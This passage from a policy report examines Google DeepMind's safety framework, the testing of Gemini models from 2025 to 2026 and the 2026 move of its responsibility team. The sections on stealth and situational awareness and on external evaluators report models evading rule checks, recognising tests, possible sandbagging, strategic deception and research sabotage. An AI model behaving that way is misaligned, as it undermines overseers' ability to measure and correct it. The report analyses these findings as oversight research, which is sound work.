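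Google DeepMind does describe one form of separation in the Flash-Lite model card, writing that the specialists who do manual red-teaming "sit outside of the model development team". That description could apply equally to a team elsewhere in the laboratory or in global affairs.

Version 3.1 of the framework does not mention the AI responsibility team. As the GovAI post points out, it refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind", although version 3.0 already did so. Google could therefore move the team to global affairs without changing the framework or breaking a commitment in it. The framework also does not guarantee that evaluators will keep their access to unreleased models or to the people who make decisions under it.

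Legal and policy executives had been involved in the framework since the beginning, alongside the laboratory's scientists. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind credits King and Tom Lue among the leaders of the work and thanks Kent Walker for his contribution. Walker's contribution does not show that he had a say in individual releases. When version 2.0 came out, Lue discussed it with the press as the laboratory's general counsel and head of governance, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

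### Disclosure and the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Outsiders can judge how well Google follows these rules only if Google discloses its findings. The main disclosure promise in version 3.1 is that Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That information may include test results and plans for safeguards. This promise does not cover a model whose risk Google considers mitigated, even if the model has reached a critical capability level. Google also reviews the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, but it does not promise to publish the results.

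Version 3.1 contains no commitment to publish test results either. Google does publish them in practice, and Google DeepMind states on its frontier safety page that full results appear in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. In November 2025, for example, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google made firmer promises to the public in voluntary agreements with governments, and these were the subject of a dispute in April 2025.

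Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, describing it as its most capable model, but had not published a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break several commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include the results of adversarial testing and, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them, dangerous-capability evaluations. In October 2023, Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct that included public reporting on advanced systems' capabilities and limits.

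Google made the third set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It agreed to be open about how it carried out safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information whose sensitivity outweighed the benefit of disclosure. It also agreed to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing its models.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". The spokesperson first said this on 2 April, and Google had not published a card when the story appeared a week later. Google did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined this one.

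Critics saw the delay as part of a wider decline. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared it to selling a car and looking into its safety later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that companies unable to keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Nolan and Kahn reported similar complaints about OpenAI and Meta. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the release broke the Seoul commitments outright.

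Google had published a model card by 9 May, when it updated the document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next to follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. Google was therefore treating the model as a preview, even though the public could already use it.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the commitments set no deadline, which gives Google a defence against the charge that it broke them, but a weak one, because safety information is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. The missing card is not evidence that Google skipped its tests, but for several weeks outsiders had to take the company's word that it had run them.

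The delay did not break the framework, because Google did not promise in version 2.0 to publish results. That version also required a governance body to approve a safety case only before general availability, so Google might have been able to release a public preview of a model at a critical capability level without that approval. There is no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached such a level. In version 3.0, Google removed this apparent loophole by extending the review to all external deployments, but neither that version nor version 3.1 sets a deadline for publishing a model card.

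## How Gemini was tested for dangerous capabilities before the move, 2025 to August 2026

Between August 2025 and August 2026, Google published results from full dangerous-capability evaluations of four Gemini models: 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash. Google mostly relied on those results for the smaller models it released in between. It concluded that none of the four had reached a critical capability level, although it could not rule out that Deep Think had done so until after that model's launch. All four reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Deep Think and 3.7 Flash also reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

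Google's documents rarely name the teams that ran the tests. Press accounts link the AI responsibility team to the CBRN work. For cyber, Google mentions a Google DeepMind cybersecurity team that checked outside testers' results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google also manually red-teams its models against its ordinary content rules, such as those on child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, places the people who do this in Trust and Safety.

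### CBRN

In its CBRN tests, Google checks whether Gemini would help a person with limited money and skill get past the steps where an attack would otherwise fail. Experts inside and outside the company first identify those steps. Testers then question the model in several ways.

The simplest test is a multiple-choice quiz that uses questions from other organisations' benchmarks. One benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers troubleshooting in virology, and another, LAB-Bench, covers laboratory biology. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), testers shuffled the answer options over 100 runs of each benchmark so that the model could not score well just by favouring the first option. The quiz measures knowledge and some reasoning. Google considers this knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is reassuring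 but a high one is hard to interpret. A model may pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it unprompted, and the quiz does not test how it would handle a confused novice's follow-up questions.

Open-ended questions are closer to real use. The model writes an answer, and specialists grade it for accuracy, completeness and whether a person could act on it. The questions range from ones a layperson might ask to ones that would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. This method can catch answers that are correct but too vague to follow, which is what graders usually found with Gemini 3 Pro. However, the testers fix the questions in advance, even for exchanges with several turns, so they can't pursue a promising reply. The graders also judge whether advice looks workable without trying it in a laboratory. In August 2025 Google had no internal open-ended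 questions on chemistry and left that subject to outside testers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work through an attack scenario stage by stage. They can follow up on the model's replies as they try to get help beyond what they could find on the web. Google used eight internal and seven external experts for Deep Think, then asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their answers come closer to measuring uplift than a quiz score does, but they are still estimates. Google acknowledged that the experts gave varying estimates of an attacker's chances without the model. If one expert puts that chance at 1% and another at 10%, doubling it adds one percentage point in the first case and ten in the second.

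The experts may also get more out of a model than the novices Google is worried about, because they know what to ask and notice mistakes. But 15 people can't try everything that a much larger group of users might.

Only an experiment with novices can show whether a model's advice works in practice. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks from a biological threat scenario, some with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google DeepMind took the preliminary results into account in its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro but gave no figures, and it acknowledged that the results came from an earlier model. This may be hard to avoid, because companies release new models faster than anyone can complete such a trial.

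### Cyberattacks

Google began its cyber work by studying more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of it AI might automate. Google also identified four skills that serious attacks require: reconnaissance, making tools, using them, and staying hidden.

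Google tests Gemini's hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. The hard ones are at the level of an experienced professional. A model gets many attempts at each challenge, and one success counts as a solution. In August 2025, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts judged that the model could probably have solved those two properly, so they counted both as solved. Google warned against a strict comparison with older models because Gemini 3 Pro had better tools.

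Gemini 3 Pro scored above the alert threshold, and its score was high enough that the test could barely measure further improvement. Google and an outside partner had already built 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to find a weakness, exploit it, explore the network and then exploit something else. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which Google took as confirmation that it was below the critical capability level. The result is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. It is weaker evidence about how much the model could help a human attacker, because the attacker could take over wherever the model got stuck, and Google did not publish how far it got.

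Deep Think also solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones in an older set of hacking tests. Google dropped these tests for Gemini 3 Pro because they added little information beyond the other tests.

### Machine-learning research

Google tests Gemini's ability to do machine-learning research with RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. In one, the model has to speed up a script that fine-tunes another model. Google leaves out two of the tasks because they need internet access. It gave Gemini 3 Pro 32 hours per task, divided into 16 two-hour attempts, and normally counted the best attempt. A score of 1 means the model matched a carefully prepared human solution.

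Deep Think averaged 0.96. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports later scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the script task, 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

Google has not published its alert threshold for this domain, but it must be above 1.27, since 3.1 Pro remained below it. A threshold above the human score makes sense because the tasks are short and self-contained and, as Google acknowledges, require less background than real research projects. Google has no separate test for the acceleration level. It reasoned that a model with a low RE-Bench score was unlikely to speed up AI research much, but this argument weakens as scores rise.

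### Harmful manipulation

Google tests manipulation through an experiment on people. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 participants in Britain through Prolific, an online platform. A group of 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Researchers recorded participants' opinions before and after, and measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. A Google DeepMind ethics committee of outside academics approved the study.

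The chatbots had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. The largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, for both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. If 20% of flashcard readers changed their view, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of chatbot users did. Google judged both models to be below the alert threshold, again without publishing the number.

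Flashcards are a weak baseline because they can't answer objections, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people better than a page of arguments, but not whether it can outperform a skilled human. Google also uses simulated users to count how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than 2.5 Pro did, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade, but Google found no evidence that this made it more effective.

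### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's misalignment tests measure whether a model could escape human oversight if it tried. In the four stealth challenges, the model must achieve a goal without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, as long as occasional checks do not catch it. The 11 situational awareness challenges test whether the model understands its own set-up. For instance, it may have to notice that its settings limit it to very short outputs, and change them to finish a longer task.

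Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each passed one stealth challenge and three awareness challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro then succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently, including the one about output limits. Google judged its performance on the other challenges too uneven to reach the alert threshold.

Models can also notice that they are in a test. In one transcript, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that its instructions were "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Google found no examples of this in the transcripts, although it used Gemini itself to speed up some of its checks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, the model could correctly tell when it was in a test environment but could not get around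 the restrictions there. Because the model can recognise tests, its low scores in the other domains are somewhat less reassuring.

### The results from Deep Think to Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google published Deep Think's model card on 1 August 2025, with the first CBRN warning for a Gemini model. The experts had found that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages of an attack, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical capability level. Google released the model with additional safeguards, including measures to block dangerous answers, software that flagged suspicious use for human review, and the option of closing accounts. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which King has co-chaired, reviewed a safety case before the launch. Google also wrote in the card that the council made release decisions, a stronger role than the advisory one Google describes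 elsewhere.

This is the clearest documented case of a CBRN test changing how Google released a model. Google launched the model before finishing the assessment and relied on its safeguards in the meantime. By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level, and it reported this conclusion without publishing the analysis.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, even though it scored significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google had revised the Frontier Safety Framework in the meantime and now tried to assess how much additional harm a model would cause in the real world, whereas it had previously concentrated on the model's capabilities. The new approach may well be better, but the change means that the absence of an alert does not show that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think.

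In February 2026 Google evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power per answer. It described the model's CBRN answers as highly accurate and actionable, but not complete enough at critical stages. In November it had called Gemini 3 Pro's answers only "occasionally actionable". Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on cyber tests and again reached the alert threshold, though Google did not publish its scores. Deep Think mode did not help with hacking, and it did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for computing costs.

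Google treats the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level as a buffer, which lets it release smaller models without repeating every test. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025), Google could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Flash because Flash was less capable. But Gemini had already used up the buffer for cyber capabilities, so Google ran more cyber tests on later models.

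Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, relies on the evaluation of 3.1 Pro in every other domain, and so does the card for 3.6 Flash. Google argued that neither model had meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Google's own figures for 3.6 Flash raise some doubt about this. The model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. On a test of long software projects, it scored 49%, compared with 12%. These benchmarks do not measure danger directly, but machine-learning research is one of the framework's domains, and the card includes no new RE-Bench score to show whether the gains made a difference there.

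Google was also building on the models' hacking skills for defence. In July, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a specialised model that helps defenders find, confirm and repair software flaws. Attackers can also use the ability to find and confirm flaws, which is one reason a cyber alert needs careful interpretation.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 with updated CBRN and cyber safeguards, according to *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. It was the first model since Deep Think to reach the CBRN alert threshold, and it did so in the month news of the transfer broke. Some of the experts who red-teamed the model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google still placed it below the critical level because average red-teaming scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get some details.

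The need for steering is a good reason, since a novice would not know how to do it. The modest average is less convincing, because a determined attacker could keep trying until the model gave one of its better answers. Google also ruled out the tracked capability level for CBRN, which covers less severe harm, with the same "reasonable confidence" as the critical level. It is surprising that a model could trigger the warning for the more serious level while remaining clearly below the lesser one, and the model card does not explain why.

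In its 26 August model card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that neither 3.7 Flash nor 3.1 Pro had reached any tracked or critical level. Google had evaluated 3.1 Pro in February, two months before it introduced tracked levels. It may have reassessed the old results or run new tests to apply those levels to 3.1 Pro, but the February model card does not cover this.

The table gives the main results as Google reported them. "None" means the model reached neither an alert threshold nor, where Google had defined one, a tracked level.

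| Model | Domain | Result | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN | Substantial uplift in some stages | Alert threshold; critical level ruled out later |
| 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges | Alert threshold |
| 2.5 Deep Think | Machine-learning research | 0.96 on RE-Bench | None |
| 2.5 Deep Think | Misalignment | 1 of 4 stealth, 3 of 11 awareness challenges | None |
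| 3 Pro (November 2025) | CBRN | Accurate answers, too little detail | None |
| 3 Pro | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | Alert threshold |
| 3 Pro | Machine-learning research | 1.04 on RE-Bench | None |
| 3 Pro | Manipulation | Odds ratio of up to 3.6 against flashcards | None |
| 3 Pro | Misalignment | 1 of 4 stealth, 3 of 11 awareness challenges | None |
| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | CBRN | Accurate and actionable, incomplete at critical stages | None |
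| 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Better than 3 Pro, no scores published | Alert threshold |
| 3.1 Pro | Machine-learning research | 1.27 on RE-Bench | None |
| 3.1 Pro | Manipulation | Odds ratio of up to 3.6 | None |
| 3.1 Pro | Misalignment | Almost 100% on three awareness challenges, uneven on others | None |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Cyber | Additional tests, no scores published | Below critical level |
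| 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | Other domains | Google relied on 3.1 Pro's results | Critical levels judged unlikely |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | CBRN | Some experts got usable help throughout both scenarios | Alert threshold |
| 3.7 Flash | Cyber | No score in the model card | Alert threshold |
| 3.7 Flash | Machine-learning research | Completes single coding tasks, not whole projects | None |
| 3.7 Flash | Manipulation | Some influence on beliefs and behaviour | None |
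| 3.7 Flash | Misalignment | Recognises tests, cannot bypass their restrictions | None |

### Why testers need access

These results depend on the resources the testers had. A poor test set-up can make a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

Testing early versions of a model leaves time to act on problems, but the released version may differ. Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. The full set of CBRN tests and the misalignment tests used an earlier version than the final one. Google judged from general capability tests that the final version was not materially different, and it ran limited additional CBRN tests as a precaution. An evaluator would need both versions to check that judgement.

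Testers also need versions without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Google tested Deep Think's capabilities without the safeguards it added for the release. Users may still get past such safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around them. Google wrote in its model cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash that it was still working to improve the models' resistance to jailbreaks.

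Computing power matters because it limits how many attempts testers can make, and an attacker may need only one success. If a model solves a hacking challenge on 2% of its attempts, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in 10 attempts, 78% in 75 and 98% in 200. Google's testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and made 75 with Gemini 3 Pro. With only 10 attempts, they could easily have concluded that a model lacked a skill it had.

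A model's developers can help testers draw out its full ability. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used a control program that made the model plan before each step and let it retry up to five times after certain errors. Google also provided tools for searching the web and reading long files. Without this support, a model might fail because it wrote a command in the wrong format, and a tester could mistake that for a lack of hacking skill. Google checked transcripts for 12 kinds of failure, including problems with tools.

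Some differences are hard to assess without knowing how a system works. Google evaluated a preliminary version of Deep Think that had a slightly different prompt and handled long outputs differently. It believed the differences did not meaningfully affect the results, but an evaluator without the developers' help might not have known about them.

Testers may also need to read a model's reasoning and records of its training. Google's reviewers read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning and found signs that the model recognised tests. They also found at least one possible example in transcripts from training. Someone who saw only the final answers could have missed these signs.

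*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources among its standards. Google's evaluators have to get much of what they need from Google DeepMind, because it builds the models.

### What external evaluators received

External evaluators had less access to the model than Google's own testers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave them an earlier version similar to the one it released, and they chose their own methods. Google selected the groups for their expertise but did not name them. It also did not report how long they had for testing, whether they could read the model's full reasoning, or whether they could test it without safeguards. When Deep Think launched, Google had only interim findings from the outside groups on CBRN and cyber risks, and the groups were still working on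 deceptive alignment.

The external evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for trained users interested in chemical or biological weapons but gave less-trained users little help, and sometimes made things worse for them. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and few of the responses were overtly harmful. In cyber tests, the model was faster than humans at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones.

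The external evaluators' most worrying finding was what Google's summary called "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They also found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth. Google found most of the external results consistent with its own. Since Google wrote the summaries, readers can't tell whether the evaluators would have presented their findings differently.

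Google does not promise to use external evaluators every time. In a 2025 statement to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Google wrote that it "may use" them when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a critical level. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports no new external tests.

Testing is restricted because a company does not want to hand over a model's weights, and an evaluator may not want to hand over test questions that the company could use in training. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used cryptography to keep both the weights and the questions secret. That was a small model from an earlier generation, so the trial does not establish that the method would suit the long tests with many tools that newer models require.

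### Outside assessments of Google's reports

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the safety tests that eight AI companies had disclosed. For Google, it examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI described their tests in detail, Meta and xAI disclosed less, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed almost nothing.

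Google's tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on biology. Google compared less well on testing conditions. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final tests on the versions they released, but did not note this for Google. It also credited Anthropic with testing versions trained to help with any request. These gaps may partly reflect what Google disclosed rather than how it tested, since it did test Deep Think without the safeguards it added for release.

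The institute listed only stealth and situational awareness tests for misalignment at Google, and readers had to consult a separate research paper for the methods. Anthropic had tested for a much wider range of behaviour, including hidden goals, flattery and attempts to sabotage safeguards. It had also examined the model's internal workings and worked with the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, to replicate some results. Google's tests mostly showed whether a model could deceive its overseers, while Anthropic's also examined whether it was inclined to. External tests of Gemini 3 Pro later covered some of what Google's tests had left out.

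Google published safety documentation more promptly after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi credited it for publishing a model card and safety results alongside Gemini 3 Pro. The framework report for that model is about 25 pages long and describes methods, numbers of participants and some of the tests' weaknesses. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published about two pages of results and referred readers to the older report for details. Without the numerical alert thresholds, outsiders can see many of the scores but can't tell how close they were to triggering a warning.

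At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one full framework report, for Gemini 3 Pro. The next report was not ready when Google DeepMind released 3.7 Flash. In the version of *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) online two days after the launch, Google DeepMind promised that the report would follow "shortly", and Google later added a link to the report. When people began using the model, they could read that it had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but they had to wait for the full account of how Google had ruled out the critical level.

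## The transfer of August 2026 and the reasons Google gave

The transfer came at the end of a summer in which Google DeepMind missed deadlines, lost well-known researchers and argued with its staff about military work.

### Late models, departures and the Pentagon agreement

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Three engineers at the laboratory blamed the delays on Google's failure to give coding enough priority, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). One of them had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and said its teams were focused on doing so.

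Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini project, left for OpenAI in the same week in June that John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on protein structures, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan about aggressive offers from rivals, colleagues who wanted shares in a company about to go public, and frustration at being behind.

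The dispute over military work was more about how Google controls the use of its models. In April, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google's AI Principles once included a comparable promise on weapons and surveillance, but Google removed it in February 2025.

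More than 580 Google employees signed an open letter to Pichai opposing the agreement and asking Google to reject all classified work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. In May a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

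Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the agreement. The best known is Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left in June. He wrote in a post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that Google had accepted it could not veto how the government used its models. Accounts of the contract differ slightly. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner called its restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's, and his colleague Andreas Kirsch dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". So the contract probably mentions these uses without effectively preventing them.

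Turner had proposed a formal alternative, a set of red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts. He wrote it in his own time, and experts in military and surveillance law reviewed it, according to his *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says they did not attend to it until Google had signed. If his account is right, this may have made some colleagues warier of joining a policy organisation, although no public evidence connects the Pentagon dispute with the transfer.

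### The leadership change of 5 August

At the end of the London working day on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. Most staff learned of the change as it became public, according to Cai's Reuters article. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day.

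Jeff Dean's departure became public minutes later. After 27 years at Google, he was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, another of its most senior engineers, to start a company intended to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Google became a founding investor. Its spokesperson said Dean's exit and Hassabis's new role were unconnected (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Turner, who had tried to win Dean's support against the Pentagon agreement, later added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* approving of Dean's exit, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the agreement.

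In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) described two competing explanations for Hassabis's move. Google presented it as a planned handover. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to make time for "the big picture".

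Independent accounts support this explanation. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development more than a year earlier, and two said that Hassabis had reduced his role in managing it soon after the project began in 2023. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said the change formalized an existing arrangement. His comment appears in 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

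Hassabis had also been working on AI policy. In July he proposed an industry-funded standards body for the United States, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Federal agencies and national laboratories would work with AI companies to test models in areas that affect national security. He had discussed parts of the plan with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of another Wall Street Journal story. A Google spokesperson told the Journal that Hassabis had chosen his new role. When he took it, the laboratory's daily management passed from a public advocate of independent testing to someone whose main task was to deliver Gemini.

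In a message quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. He called for "absolute intention and velocity".

Many people at the laboratory saw the change as a loss of autonomy. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, had gradually brought it closer to the rest of the company, and had now replaced a chief executive with a senior vice-president. One engineer told Nolan that this was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and that many colleagues were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

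The location of Google's AI leadership added to the worry. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating that leadership in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu had moved. Hassabis remained in London, where DeepMind had begun. Google denied that power was shifting to California. It said that much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London and that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

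Both explanations could be true. Hassabis may have wanted to step back, and Google may have used the opportunity to tie the laboratory more closely to the company. His motives matter less to the evaluators than what Google did with the laboratory's teams. Google's assurance of research autonomy did not help the people Google then moved out of the laboratory.

### From the all-hands meeting to the internal email

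At a meeting of the whole laboratory on 6 August, the day after the leadership change, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that daily work would stay the same. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind to Google's corporate reporting structure, two people told Cai. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

Cai did not name the teams. Human resources and public policy would fit the description "nontechnical", and the laboratory had its own policy staff. The AI responsibility team fits less well, because testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is technical work. Google's leaders may have thought of the team mainly as a governance function, they may have added it to the plan later, or "nontechnical" may have been a loose description of a mixed group of teams.

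Woo made the AI responsibility team's part in the plan public about three weeks later by reporting on the internal email. The team would move in early September, within about a week of the story. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer as part of a broader effort to integrate the laboratory with the rest of Google, which is consistent with what staff heard on 6 August.

There is no public evidence that any particular finding led to the transfer. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CBRN alert threshold that month, so someone could suspect that Google moved the evaluators for producing an awkward result. A week before releasing the model, Google told staff that teams were leaving, and it published the result. It may already have known the result internally when it told staff, so the dates do not settle whether the result influenced the transfer.

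Some safety work stayed at Google DeepMind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* lists teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security among those that remained, which is more detail than Drecksler gives. It is a short digest that cites no sources, so its details need confirmation. If they are right, Google separated the people who assess certain dangers from those who study or improve the same models' behaviour.

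Daily News also reports the most specific assurance to staff in these retellings, which is that the AI responsibility team would keep access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. That would let the testers keep making many attempts at each task, but they could still receive a model too late to test it properly.

Neither Blueprint for Free Speech nor Drecksler quotes the email or describes any promises about the team's remit, staffing or freedom to publish. The team could, for example, keep its full remit but lose the staff to carry it out, or continue studying chatbots' effects on users but need approval from policy executives before publishing an unflattering result.

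### Google's public explanation

In a brief statement to the Journal, which Blueprint for Free Speech reproduces, Google said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. It said that bringing its AI responsibility teams "closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. According to Blueprint, Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes.

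In the statement, Google mainly argues that the transfer would improve coordination. Several groups at Google have done related work, and people in separate organisations can duplicate tests or fail to share what they learn. For instance, a team that handles complaints about a chatbot might notice that some users are becoming dependent on it, and might tell researchers who study psychological effects sooner if both groups had the same managers.

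Google did not say which teams it was bringing together, but Trust and Safety is the most likely candidate. Digital Watch placed Trust and Safety in global affairs in early 2024. If it was still there in August 2026, the transfer put King's team in the same organisation as most of Google's former AI Principles reviewers, which would make the coordination argument fairly plausible.

Google's explanation is still incomplete. The transfer brought the team closer to global affairs but took it further from Gemini's developers. In April 2024, Google had moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind so that they would be closer to where it built the models. Both kinds of closeness are useful, and a company can reasonably change its mind about which matters more, but Google's statement did not explain what had changed since 2024 or how it would make up for the greater distance from the developers.

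Google also did not explain in its statement why it chose global affairs as the common home. It could have brought its responsibility teams together inside Google DeepMind, or in a separate unit reporting to Pichai. Either arrangement would have made coordination easier without placing evaluators in the organisation that lobbies for the company. Global affairs has some relevant strengths, since it also handles compliance and Google's relations with regulators, but Google did not make that argument in the statement.

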